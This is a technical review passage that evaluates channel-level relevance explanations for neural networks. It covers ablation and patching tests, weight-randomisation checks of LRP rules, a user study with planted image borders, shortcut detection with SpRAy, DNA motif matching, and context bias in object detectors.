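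In their 2020 paper, Cho and colleagues measured a channel's activation instead of the network's output. They also reversed the procedure by keeping the selected part of the input and altering the rest. If the selection contains everything the channel responds to, the activation should stay the same.

They ran the test on the network for hand gestures and compared three conditions. The first preserved the highly activated period, which is the union of the receptive fields of the channel's strongest nodes. The second preserved the same number of time points, chosen for their high relevance under LRP. The third, labelled "random", preserved nothing. Outside the preserved part, they picked 20 to 100 percent of the points at random and replaced them with values drawn from a normal distribution, reversed their signs, or set them to zero. They then measured the absolute change in the channel's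 activations. The table shows how much smaller this change was, in percent, when they preserved the highly activated period than in each of the other two conditions.

| Noise | Compared with | 20% altered | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | nothing preserved | 10.1 | 11.0 | 11.4 | 11.7 | 12.4 |
| Gaussian | LRP | 5.7 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Reversed sign | nothing preserved | 17.3 | 11.2 | 10.4 | 12.3 | 15.0 |
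| Reversed sign | LRP | 4.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Zero | nothing preserved | 20.3 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 20.0 | 21.2 |
| Zero | LRP | 5.9 | 2.1 | 0.3 | -0.4 | -0.4 |

The advantage over LRP is about 5 points under Gaussian noise at every rate, but it disappears when most of the remaining points become zero. The standard deviations in the comparisons with LRP are 2 to 4 points, so the differences of less than one point are not meaningful.

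Even the 5 points are weak evidence, because the design favours the highly activated period. A node's activation depends only on its receptive field, so preserving the whole field keeps the activation unchanged, however much noise the rest of the series contains. The highly activated period contains the whole field of every node above the threshold, so these nodes cannot change during the test, and all the measured change comes from weaker nodes. LRP may spread the same number of preserved points over more of the series, in which case the strong nodes can lose some of their inputs.

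Node B2 of the small network shows why the type of noise matters. It subtracts the third input, 0, from the fourth, 1. Its receptive field has two points, so LRP is also allowed to preserve two inputs. Under LRP-0 only the fourth input has any relevance, so the other three tie for second place. If the first input is chosen, the third is not preserved. Gaussian noise might then change the third input from 0 to 2, which would lower B2 from 1 to 0. Setting that input to zero or reversing its sign would leave it unchanged. LRP-0 tends to miss inputs near zero, and only Gaussian noise changes those inputs much. This may be why LRP catches up with the receptive field under the other two kinds of noise.

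A harder test would let each method preserve fewer time steps than one receptive field contains. A second-layer node in the gesture network has a receptive field of about 102 time steps, so the limit could be 20. The methods would then have to identify which steps within the field matter, which the highly activated period cannot do because it does not distinguish between them.

Altering the input can also create the pattern that the channel detects. The series (2, 2, 2, 2) contains no rise, so both nodes of channel B are at zero. Setting the first input to zero creates a rise from 0 to 2 and increases B1 to 2, even though the original input did not activate the channel. Zintgraf and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing replacements from a model of the surrounding pixels, but this requires many more runs.

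### Changing the channel and watching the output

Suppose that the small network has a ReLU on its output:

output = max(0, A1 + 2·A2 - B1 - B2)

For the series (1, 2, 0, 1), the output is still 3, and the channel relevances are still 5 and -2. Removing channel A leaves a sum of -2, which the ReLU turns into 0. The output therefore falls by 3, although channel A's relevance is 5. It cannot fall further because the ReLU keeps it from going below zero. The relevance of 5 is correct in the sense that it and channel B's -2 add up to the output, but it does not predict the effect of removing channel A.

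The measured effect also depends on what replaces the channel's activations. Zero ablation sets them to zero. Mean ablation uses the channel's average over a dataset. Resampled ablation copies the activations from another input. Suppose that channel A averages 2 at each node and that the other input is the series (0, 1, 1, 0):

| Replacement for channel A | A1, A2 | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
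| none | 3, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| zero | 0, 0 | 0 | 3 |
| average | 2, 2 | 4 | -1 |
| activations from the other series | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |

Zero ablation compares the input with one in which the channel detects nothing, while mean ablation compares it with one in which the channel's activation is typical. The drop under mean ablation is negative here because the second node, which counts double, is below its average.

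All three replacements can put the network into a state that never occurred in training. If a series has no negative values, the sum of two inputs is at least as large as their difference, so channel A is always at least as active as channel B. Zero ablation leaves channel A at 0 and channel B at 1, which no such series could produce. Training did not determine how the output layer should respond to this combination.

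A channel's average can also be an unnatural value. A channel that is at 10 in a tenth of all pictures and at 0 in the rest has an average of 1, a value it never takes. Zhang and McMillan (2025) decided against mean ablation in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* because averages can inject signals that resemble real features, though they acknowledge that zeros can also create unnatural states. Resampling uses only values that the channel actually takes, but it may combine activations for a dog's fur with activations for a car's wheels. The result also depends on which input supplies the activations, so one should average over many draws.

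A drop of zero does not prove that a channel is irrelevant, because another channel may be enough on its own, as in the earlier example with min(1, C + D). This is one reason to test channels in combination.

### Pairs of channels in VGG-16

Xiong and colleagues used ablation to test joint relevance, the relevance that passes through chosen channels in several layers. To isolate the effect of two channels acting together, they remove each one separately and then both. If f is the output, the joint contribution of channels c and d is

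C(c, d) = f - f(without c) - f(without d) + f(without both)

The subtraction removes what each channel does independently of the other. For more than two layers, the formula has one term for removing each subset of the chosen channels. It adds the term if the subset has an even number of channels and subtracts it if the number is odd.

A small example network has two lower channels with activations E = 2 and F = 1, two upper channels G = E + F = 3 and H = E = 2, and an output of G + H = 5. Removing E leaves an output of 1, removing G leaves 2, and removing both leaves 0. The joint contribution of E and G is therefore 5 - 1 - 2 + 0 = 2, which is the amount E contributes through G. Their joint relevance under LRP-0 is also 2.

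F and H are not connected. Removing F reduces the value from 5 to 4, removing H reduces it to 3, and removing both reduces it to 2, so their joint contribution is 5 - 4 - 3 + 2 = 0. Their joint relevance is also 0. But removing both causes a drop of 3, which equals the sum of their separate relevances.

Xiong and colleagues computed joint contributions for pairs of channels in two late convolutional layers of VGG-16, using 100 random ImageNet pictures. They also tested clusters of positions in VGG-16 and single nodes in a small digit classifier. The table gives the correlation of each score with the joint contribution:

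| Score | Digit classifier, two layers | Digit classifier, three layers | VGG-16, channels | VGG-16, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Sum of separate relevances | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.33 |
| Drop when removing all of them (occlusion) | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Sum of activations | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.16 |

For pairs of channels, the correlation is 0.53 for joint relevance, 0.04 for occlusion, and almost exactly zero for summed relevance. This is good evidence that a backward pass through two chosen channels captures information about their interaction that single-channel scores do not. A correlation of 0.53 still accounts for only 28 percent of the variation, and for clusters, joint relevance does only slightly better than the other scores.

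The yardstick favours joint relevance, however, because both measure what passes through all the chosen parts. The other scores include the separate effects that the joint contribution subtracts, as the example of F and H shows. The low value for occlusion therefore does not mean that ablation is a poor test of a single channel, and the yardstick itself consists of ablations. The experiment also does not compare a single channel's relevance with the effect of removing that channel, which is the comparison most users of channel relevance would need. The heatmaps and channel names also remain untested.

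### Pruning as a test

Pruning, which permanently removes channels to make a network smaller, is a practical test of channel scores because removing the lowest-scoring channels should do the least damage. Yeom and colleagues tried this with LRP on image classifiers. According to the summary in *REACH* (Ngorima, Helberg and Davel, 2026), LRP preserved accuracy better than scores based on weight size or gradients at the same degree of compression. Yeom and colleagues attributed this to conservation, which makes scores comparable across layers without further adjustment.

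Ngorima and colleagues did not find the same advantage in a different kind of network, one that estimates how the path between a transmitter and a moving vehicle distorts a radio signal. (They use "channel" for the radio path and "filter" for what this report calls a channel.) The network has five blocks with 256 filters each. They scored each filter by the absolute value of activation times gradient, averaged over positions and recordings. This absolute value is the magnitude of LRP-0 relevance. They avoided the epsilon rule because skip connections can bring its denominator close to zero.

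They kept the 96 best filters in each block, set the convolutional output of the other 160 to zero, and trained the remaining weights further. They repeated this with three random seeds for each way of choosing filters:

| Filters chosen by | Increase in error |
|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 0.18 dB |
| Taylor score, based on gradients | 0.27 dB |
| Random choice | 0.37 dB |
| Relevance | 0.49 dB |

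An increase of 0.49 decibels is about 12 percent more squared error. Relevance did worst, though all the differences are small.

One explanation is that the researchers scored one output and removed another. They measured relevance at the end of each block, after a skip connection had added the block's input to its convolutional output, but removed only the convolutional output. When they scored that output directly, the ranking of the filters had almost no relation to the first one, with a rank correlation of -0.15. The experiment therefore suggests that it matters where relevance is measured in a network with skip connections, and it is weaker evidence against relevance as a score.

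Further training also makes pruning a lenient test, because the remaining filters can learn to replace the removed ones, so even a random choice does fairly well. Selecting inputs was a stricter test, because training could not restore the information in the missing inputs. A network trained on the 1,020 most relevant of 5,200 input values had 2.67 decibels less error than one trained on a random selection of the same size. But the gradient alone selected inputs about as well as the full score, so this result does not show that multiplying by the input helped.

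Pruning mainly tests the lowest-ranked channels, using scores averaged over many inputs. Scores that correctly identify useless channels can still be wrong about which useful channels determined a particular prediction.

### Patching in language models

Activation patching is resampled ablation with a carefully chosen second input. In a language model, the two inputs are usually prompts that differ in one respect. Copying one component's activation from one run to the other shows how much of the difference in output depends on that component. Because the prompts are similar, the copied value is usually more consistent with the network's other activations than a zero would be.

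Intervening on each component requires a separate run, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues estimate the effects with relevance patching (RelP), which multiplies the change in activation by a coefficient from the LRP backward pass. In the small network, channel A's coefficients are 1 and 2. Replacing its activations of 3 and 1 with the 1 and 1 from the other series should change the output by (1 - 3)·1 + (1 - 1)·2 = -2, and the output does fall from 3 to 1. The estimate fails when the change is large enough to switch a node off. For zero ablation, the estimate is -5, but the ReLU limits the fall to 3.

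Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared estimated and measured effects on 100 prompts in eight models: three sizes of GPT-2, two of Pythia, two of Qwen2, and Gemma2-2B. RelP's advantage over plain gradients was clearest for the MLP outputs and for the residual stream, the running sum to which each transformer layer adds its result.

This test comes closest of any in this section to checking relevance against the effect of changing a component. However, it supports RelP's modified score, not ordinary relevance, and its prompts all use the same task, identifying which of two people receives something.

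In another experiment, the researchers used 300 examples to find circuits, small sets of components that together perform a task, and tested the circuits on 100 new examples. They left the first third of each circuit out of the test because early components often process specific words that may not appear in the new examples.

### When the output returns by another route

A heatmap can pass a test on the output even if the highlighted pixels affect the output through the wrong channels. Zhang and McMillan showed this with the insertion score, defined here as the average class probability as pixels are added to a blank picture. They optimised heatmaps directly for this score. On VGG-16, these heatmaps scored 0.73, compared with 0.49 for the best ordinary method they tested.

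They then checked whether the high score depended on the channels that support the original prediction. In the last block of convolutional layers, they set channels to zero one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the class probability most, until the probability had halved. With these channels still at zero, they measured the insertion score again and computed

ρ = insertion score without these channels / original insertion score

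If a heatmap's pixels work through the same channels as the full picture, ρ should be low. On 3,000 ImageNet pictures, the results were:

| Heatmaps | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary methods | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.38 to 0.46 |
| Optimised for insertion | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The optimised maps kept about 80 percent of their score without the channels that had supported the prediction. Removing the same number of random channels hardly changed any method's score, so the difference comes from these particular channels. Zhang and McMillan call this effect pathway rerouting. The selected pixels, together with the blank area around them, had activated other channels that also lead to the class. Even when it started from a black picture, the same optimisation made VGG-16 predict a requested class in 95 percent of attempts.

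The proposed remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any optimisation step that would move a hidden activation further from its value for the original picture. On VGG-16, the stricter version lowered ρ to 0.36 and kept an insertion score of 0.51. Successful predictions from black pictures fell to 0.1 percent.

The ratio depends on one layer, a greedy choice of channels and zero ablation, and no particular value separates a faithful map from an unfaithful one. In a vision transformer, the researchers removed image patches instead of channels. AttnLRP had a ratio of 0.47 and the optimised maps had 0.45, too close for this version of the test to separate them. The experiments on convolutional networks did not include LRP.

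For a conditional relevance map, one can avoid rerouting by controlling the route. One changes an input, lets only the chosen channel respond, and holds the other channels in its layer at their original activations. The change in the output then measures what that input contributes through that channel, which is what the map is supposed to show. In the small network, setting each input to zero in this way gives:

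| Input set to zero | Relevance through A | Measured drop | Relevance through B | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | -2 | -1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 2 | 2 | -1 | -1 |

The conditional maps are right in all but one case. The map assigns the second input a relevance of -2, but removing that input can lower channel B by only 1, because the ReLU then sets B1 to zero.

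### Randomising the weights

The tests so far change an input or an activation. One can also randomise the network's weights and recompute the explanation. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot depend much on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this test in 2018, randomising the weights layer by layer, starting from the output.

Several modified forms of backpropagation fail it, including some rules of LRP. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, traced the failure to rules that use only positive contributions. Under the z-plus rule, the shares that a node passes down are never negative and add up to one. Suppose that each layer has two nodes and that the shares are the same in every layer:

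- The first node passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first node below and 0.3 to the second.
- The second node passes 0.4 to the first node below and 0.6 to the second.

Starting with a relevance of 1 at the first node gives (0.7, 0.3) one layer down, (0.61, 0.39) after two layers and (0.583, 0.417) after three. Starting at the second node gives (0.4, 0.6), (0.52, 0.48) and (0.556, 0.444). The difference between the two shrinks by 70 percent at each layer, because every layer mixes the relevance further and none separates it again. After a few more layers the two heatmaps are practically identical.

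Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of non-negative matrices generally approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The layers above can then change the strength or sign of the heatmap but not its pattern. LRP-0 avoids this because its shares can be negative. If each node passes 2 times its relevance to one node below and -1 times to the other, the difference between the relevance vectors from the two starting points triples at each layer.

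They measured the effect in trained networks by replacing the relevance at the top with random numbers, propagating two such sets down, and computing the cosine similarity of the results. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the similarity reached at least 0.99 for almost every method that modifies backpropagation. The exceptions were LRP-0, DeepLIFT and, on VGG-16, the alpha-beta rule with a high α of 5. In a network with only six layers, the z-plus rule brought the similarity above 0.999999. The rule's heatmaps for a cat and a dog on VGG-16 were almost indistinguishable, as in the earlier comparison of rules.

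Combining rules helps only partly. When Sixt and colleagues used LRP-0 in the fully connected layers of VGG-16 and an alpha-beta rule in the layers below, randomising the weights did change the heatmap, but mostly by making whole areas stronger or weaker without changing the detail within them. The combination did not solve the problem on ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer.

The result matters for conditional relevance maps, which often use z-plus in the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues started from the top of the network, but the same argument applies to a pass that continues from a hidden channel through many z-plus layers. If two high-level channels are active in the same place, their maps may highlight nearly the same pixels even if the channels detect different patterns. The maps can still show where each channel matters, because convolutions mix relevance between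 distant positions only slowly. Their fine detail is less reliable, though this problem should be smaller for channels near the input.

### The reply from LRP's authors

Several of the researchers who introduced LRP responded in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), which begins with a contradiction between two tests. LRP and guided backpropagation, a related method, did poorly in a test that randomised the network's weights. But they clearly beat gradient-based methods in a test that replaced the highest-rated parts of 1,000 pictures with blurred copies and measured the fall in the prediction. Blurring keeps each area's colours, so it produces less unnatural pictures than black patches would.

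Their first objection is that the randomisation test favours noisy heatmaps. The test usually compares the heatmaps from before and after randomisation with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which contains the covariance of the two maps. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so they are scored as very different, which counts as a good result, and a method that returned random numbers would pass. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so gradient-based methods gain an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

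The second objection is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no choice of weights above them can make the grass affect the output. In a ResNet-34, randomising one late layer barely changed the scores of the 1,000 classes, because most of the signal bypassed that layer through a skip connection. A faithful heatmap should therefore barely change either.

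Strongly activated channels also tend to remain influential. Suppose that one group of activations is at least K times as large as another, and that the weights above are random with a mean of zero. Binder and colleagues give the probability that the smaller activations contribute at least as much as the larger ones as

P = 1/2 - (1/π) · arctan(K / γ), with γ = √(number of small activations / number of large ones)

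For two groups of equal size and K = 5, this is about 6 percent. The researchers saw the same tendency in VGG-16 when they randomised everything above layer 12. Heatmaps of the output before and after randomisation were similar, and both resembled a heatmap that started from the summed activations of layer 12.

Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the weights do. They argue that the check should be used to test whether the explanation changes at all, not to rank the methods that pass. This is convincing about the check, but it does not answer the argument about non-negative matrices. The cosine similarities came from trained networks with their weights intact, and noise in other methods cannot explain why the z-plus rule gives a cat and a dog almost the same heatmap.

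The two tests may contradict each other because most ImageNet pictures have one main object, as Sixt and colleagues point out. A heatmap that marks this object regardless of the class being explained will do well on the test that blurs the marked pixels and badly on the test that randomises the upper layers. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes a related account, in which these heatmaps represent the input information that the network uses rather than a score for each input. On this view, random weights do not disturb the process that produces the pattern.

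Randomising the layers above a channel should leave a heatmap that starts at the channel exactly the same, because the heatmap does not use those layers. Channel relevance and conditional maps should change, because they are supposed to describe how those layers use the channel. If the same channels still rank highest after randomisation, much of their rank is probably due to strong activation rather than to anything the upper layers learned.

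## Testing channel explanations with people and known features

An explanation can pass an intervention test and still mislead its reader. To check for this, researchers need cases where they can establish the right answer independently of the explanation. They can plant a feature in the training data, look for flaws that people can see in the pictures, or choose a field such as genetics, where scientists have already catalogued the patterns a good network should find.

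### A user study with a planted border

Achtibat and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of VGG-16 on ImageNet pictures, some with a thick black border. In the training data for one copy, the border network, only pictures from 30 randomly chosen classes had the border, so it was a clue to the class. In the training data for the other, the control network, every picture had the border, so it carried no information about the class.

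Cropping the border out of the test pictures showed how much each network relied on it. In the border network, cropping lowered the class score by 31 percent on average, and by at least 20 percent for every picture in the study. In the control network, the score changed by less than 2 percent. The study took its right answers from these measurements, which don't involve relevance.

The participants were 125 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 25 of them were assigned to each explanation method. Each participant saw explanations for 14 pictures, seven from each network. Every picture had the border, and participants had to say whether the border had influenced the prediction.

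Four of the groups saw a single heatmap per picture, from LRP, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients or SHAP. In this study, SHAP estimated Shapley values for patches of the picture. The fifth group saw the four most relevant channels in the last convolutional layer. Each channel came with its conditional relevance map, a masked copy of the picture, masked reference samples chosen by RelMax, and a short text label.

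| Explanation | Correct answers | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with RelMax | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time. CRP's lead over each of the other methods is too large to plausibly be due to chance (p < 0.0008).

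With CRP, participants detected reliance on the border in 89.1 percent of cases and recognised its absence in 72.6 percent. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 74.9 and 52.6 percent, so participants wrongly reported reliance in almost half of the cases where the network did not use the border. Every method produced more false alarms than misses. One reason may be that the question mentioned the border. Another is that the LRP and Grad-CAM heatmaps sometimes put a lot of relevance on the border even for the control network.

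Users' confidence did not match their accuracy. Those using integrated gradients were the most confident, although they did hardly better than chance. People rated LRP the clearest method, but its users were right only 57 percent of the time. CRP had the lowest rating for clarity, but it differed from Grad-CAM by less than the standard errors.

The most informative comparison is between CRP and ordinary LRP, because both divide up the output by the same rules. CRP's advantage of 24 percentage points must come from what it adds, but the study can't show whether that is the separate maps, the reference samples or the labels. The labels are a particular concern because the researchers, who knew about the border, edited MILAN's drafts where they thought it necessary, and a label that mentioned a black frame would almost reveal the answer. Another group that saw only the labels, or saw the maps,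 samples and labels for four randomly chosen channels, would have helped to separate these effects.

A border is also easy to find because it always lies at the edge of the picture, away from the object, and the participants knew what to look for. The study left out pictures in which the border had a moderate effect. Someone checking a real network may not know which feature to suspect, and the feature may overlap with the object, as the object's colour does.

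The study also did not test whether the relevance scores of individual channels were correct. If two channels both respond to the border, swapping their relevance scores would probably not change anyone's answer.

### Watermarks in ImageNet

Nobody planted the watermark on the picture of a safe, a flaw that CRP traced to channels for white strokes. To see how much it mattered, Achtibat and colleagues set the 20 channels with the highest relevance inside the watermark to zero, one after another. The network still recognised the safe without these channels, although they had contributed to the prediction.

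For comparison, the researchers removed channels from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 in order of relevance for the whole picture. Averaged over 250 pictures, removing the top 14 of the 512 channels lowered the output by 85 percent, and removing the top 20 lowered it by 95 percent. The safe experiment used a different layer and a slightly different version of the network, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the watermark channels were much less important than the top channels usually are.

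One picture is little evidence for Achtibat and colleagues' conclusion that the network works properly on safes without watermarks. Channels outside the chosen 20 may also have carried information about the watermark. Erasing the watermark from the picture would have been a more direct test.

The same procedure gave a different result for a picture of a man in swimming trunks standing in water. The five most relevant channels seemed to respond to his upper body, skin and hair, and to the water, but none seemed to respond to the trunks. Setting channels for bare skin to zero quickly lowered the network's confidence in "swimming trunks".

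The researchers also started from one of the watermark channels, filter 361, and looked for the classes in which it is most relevant. They found similar watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. People can easily miss the thin, pale lettering, but it is visible once the conditional map shows where to look. The pictures themselves are therefore independent evidence for the interpretation of the channel. The pictures that activate the watermark channels most strongly show white strokes but no sign of watermarks, so activation alone would not have exposed the problem.

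Filter 361 is also highly relevant for "puma" and "spiderweb", where its relevance falls on the puma's whiskers and the threads of the web. Pruning the filter would remove a shortcut from several classes, but also useful evidence from these two. Achtibat and colleagues suggest a correction that applies only to the classes that use the shortcut.

Researchers tested a network that classifies skin lesions by adding and removing a suspicious pattern instead of deleting channels. Channel 248 of the last convolutional layer seemed to respond to colourful band-aids, which appear in many pictures of the dataset. The researchers copied the activations from a band-aid into 160 pictures without one. The score for harmless moles rose most, and the score for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, fell most. When they replaced the band-aids in 25 other pictures with activations from plain skin, the score for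 harmless moles fell.

Channel 248 gained relevance in the first experiment and lost it in the second, as we would expect from its name. But the researchers copied the activations of every channel in that area, so the change in the scores shows the effect of band-aids as a whole rather than of channel 248 alone.

### Finding planted shortcuts without being told

Correcting for a shortcut usually requires knowing which pictures contain it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested whether relevance can identify those pictures. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to other cues.) They computed relevance with CRP and grouped pictures with similar relevance, a procedure called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). If a network classifies some faces by the mouth and others by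 a watermark, the two kinds should form separate groups.

They trained small image classifiers on nine datasets, eight of which they built with a very strong shortcut. In one version of a task about smiling, 98 percent of smiling faces had an opaque watermark and 98 percent of unsmiling faces had a faint one. The 800 training pictures therefore included only eight smiling faces with a faint watermark and eight unsmiling faces with an opaque one. The ninth dataset, microscope pictures of ovarian follicles, already contained a shortcut because mature follicles tend to be larger.

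The networks clearly learned the shortcuts. On the smiling task, their accuracy averaged 51.3 percent across the four combinations of expression and watermark, and was 7.3 percent in the worst combination.

Grouping by relevance gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. It failed on both versions of a blond-hair task, where gender was the shortcut, and on one version of the smiling task. It also failed on one of two versions of a cancer task, where the shortcut was the tint of each hospital's slides. Even some of the successes took a long search through layers, settings and clustering methods. Delzer and Bender knew what they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't would have found the same groups.

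This is an indirect test of channel explanations, because the clustering may have failed even if the relevance scores were right. The data also contained so few exceptions that there was little to cluster. The failure on gender may have a different cause. A network can recognise gender from beards, hairstyles, make-up and the shape of the chin, so the shortcut may not correspond to any one channel or small group of channels.

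Delzer and Bender then used the labels to correct the networks. One of their methods, RR-ClArC, trains the network further with an added penalty:

penalty = (∇_a [m · f(a)] · v)²

Here a is the list of activations in a chosen layer, f(a) contains the class scores, and v is the direction in which the activations differ between pictures with and without the shortcut. The penalty is large if moving the activations along v changes the scores. The vector m has one entry per class, and setting an entry to zero exempts that class from the penalty. Such a correction could in principle remove the watermark shortcut from "safe" without affecting "puma" and "spiderweb".

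The table shows the average accuracy over the four groups of test pictures, before the correction and after it with each kind of label.

| Task | Shortcut | Before | True labels | Labels from relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, version 1 | brightness of the background | 51.1% | 79.6% | 86.8% |
| Brightness of a square, version 2 | brightness of the background | 68.1% | 92.4% | 90.4% |
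| Smiling | watermark | 51.3% | 68.7% | 57.0% |
| Cancer | tint of the slide | 75.4% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| Follicle maturity | size | 72.5% | 79.8% | 68.8% |

The labels from relevance worked well for the artificial squares, gave a small improvement for smiling, and made the follicle classifier worse. Small differences mean little because, in every dataset except the follicles, the validation data used to choose the settings contained only two pictures from each rare group.

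Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most accurate method overall, with the highest average accuracy on six of the nine datasets, including both versions of the blond-hair task. It generates altered pictures that change the network's prediction, and an expert judges whether the true class has changed too. It uses neither relevance nor labels for the shortcut, but the expert in these tests was a network trained on unbiased data, so the method had information that the others lacked.

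### Matching channels to DNA motifs

In genetics, channel explanations can be checked against independent biological knowledge. The zebrafish network in *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* learned to predict DNA accessibility without any information about motifs, but biologists have catalogued many motifs and know in which tissues the proteins that bind to them are active.

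The statistical tests selected 112 of the 352 channels in the five convolutional layers and linked them to particular cell types. To identify the pattern for a channel and a cell type, the researchers

1. took the 500 sequences in which the channel was most relevant for that cell type,
2. computed a conditional relevance map for each sequence,
3. grouped similar high-scoring stretches into patterns with the program TF-MoDISco, and
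4. compared each pattern with the 1,019 motifs in a public database, JASPAR.

In the first layer, one channel linked to the endoderm, the tissue that forms the gut, matched the motif of the protein GATA2. A channel linked to the skin matched TP73, and one linked to the neural crest matched TFAP2E. All three proteins have known roles in those tissues. Across all layers, motifs from the SOX family were common for nerve tissue. Motifs from the HOX and T-box families were common for the rear part of the mesoderm, the middle layer of the embryo.

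The agreement between motif and tissue is better evidence than the motif match alone, because almost any pattern will resemble one of the 1,019 motifs. The paper controls the error rate for selecting channels but not for matching motifs.

There is also no comparison with maps through other channels, which might have revealed the same motifs. The sequences were chosen to be specific to each cell type, so they were probably rich in that cell type's motifs anyway. The results are therefore good evidence that the network learned real biology, but weaker evidence that a given channel detects a given motif. In the first layer, one could check this directly by comparing the motif with the channel's 21-letter kernel.

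A simulation in the same paper tests the method where the role of every channel is certain. The researchers invented 32 motifs of eight letters and built a network by hand with one channel for each. They then decided which motifs affected the measured outcome and which channels the network used:

| | Network uses the channel | Network ignores the channel |
|---|---|---|
| Motif affects the outcome | 8 channels | 8 channels |
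| Motif has no effect | 8 channels (shortcuts) | 8 channels |

In one run with 2,000 sequences, five of the eight channels with the highest relevance were shortcuts. Their conditional maps recovered the motifs as cleanly as those of the other channels. The relevance scores correctly reflected the network's use of these channels, but a clean motif doesn't show whether the pattern matters in nature.

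The statistical tests compare relevance with the measured outcomes, and in the same run they selected exactly the eight channels that were both used and informative. But in another version of the simulation, some shortcut motifs tended to occur together with real motifs that the network ignored. With enough data, the tests also selected these shortcuts, because their relevance carried information about the outcome.

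The simulated network adds up its channels, so each channel's relevance equals its contribution. The simulation is a good test of how to choose channels, but not of whether relevance propagation works in deep networks.

### Background features in detection and segmentation

An object detector draws a box around each object and names it, and a segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel. Ordinary heatmaps for these networks often just resemble the box or outline the network has already produced. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) therefore adapts CRP to both kinds of network. For a detector, the backward pass starts at the class score of one box. For a segmentation network, it starts with a relevance of 1 at every pixel assigned to the class and 0 elsewhere.

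People have already marked the objects in the standard datasets for these tasks, so one can measure how much of a channel's relevance falls outside the object:

context score = positive relevance outside the object / all positive relevance

The context score is an average over pictures. If a conditional map has a positive relevance of 6 inside the box and 2 outside it, the score for that picture is 2/8 = 0.25.

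To check the context scores, Dreyer and colleagues replaced the background with noise, grey or random colours. They measured how much each channel's relevance changed, as a fraction of the larger of its values before and after the replacement. In four networks, the correlation between this change and the context score ranged from 0.55 to 0.80. Context scores computed from activation maps had only slightly lower correlations, from 0.50 to 0.71, but they were much too high, with a typical error of 0.40 compared with 0.17 for conditional maps. This happens because a channel for the pattern of giraffe skin, for example, is active on every giraffe in the picture, including those outside the box being explained.

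Both sides of this comparison are relevance scores, so the correlation shows that the method is consistent with itself, but not that the background affects the output. Dreyer and colleagues tested for that effect by changing the picture and the channels.

The detector YOLOv6 seemed to use channels for dogs when it detected frisbees. When the researchers painted over the dog in one picture, the detector no longer found the frisbee. They also set the dog channels to zero in many pictures. This lowered the frisbee score by about 6 percent when a dog was present and had no significant effect when there was none. The lack of effect in pictures without dogs shows that these channels were not simply detecting frisbees.

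Surfboards gave a similar result. Removing channels for people affected surfboard detection more than removing channels for surfboards affected person detection. This is consistent with the training data, where 97 percent of surfboards appear with a person but only 5 percent of people appear with a surfboard. Here the interpretation of the channels agrees with an intervention, a control and a statistic that is independent of the network.

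As with filter 361, the role of a channel depended on the class. One channel for wavy textures responded to water around boats, but also to bird feathers and blankets on beds. Its context score therefore has to be computed separately for each class.

### Accurate scores and readable ones

To compare ways of scoring channels, Dreyer and colleagues also removed the highest-scoring channels first and measured how far the output fell. The table shows averages over 100 predictions per network, and a higher number means that the influential channels were removed sooner. The last column shows how much a channel's score varied between objects of the same class, given as a range over the four networks. Low variation makes explanations easier to learn and compare.

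| Channel score | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, epsilon rule | 4.32 | 3.24 | 2.39 | 1.45 | 0.65 to 1.12 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 4.90 | 2.78 | 2.02 | 1.34 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| LRP, z-plus rule | 4.57 | 2.52 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 0.19 to 0.47 |
| Gradient | 4.81 | 3.66 | 1.81 | 1.09 | 0.56 to 0.98 |
| Highest activation | 3.03 | 2.10 | 1.46 | 0.83 | 0.09 to 0.28 |

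Relevance identified influential channels better than activation did in all four networks, which directly supports using it to rank channels. Among the propagation rules, however, there was a trade-off between accuracy and readability. The epsilon rule was the most accurate in three networks, but its scores varied the most. The z-plus rule's scores varied the least of the rules, but it was less accurate in those three networks. Activation scores varied even less but were the least accurate at identifying what the network used.

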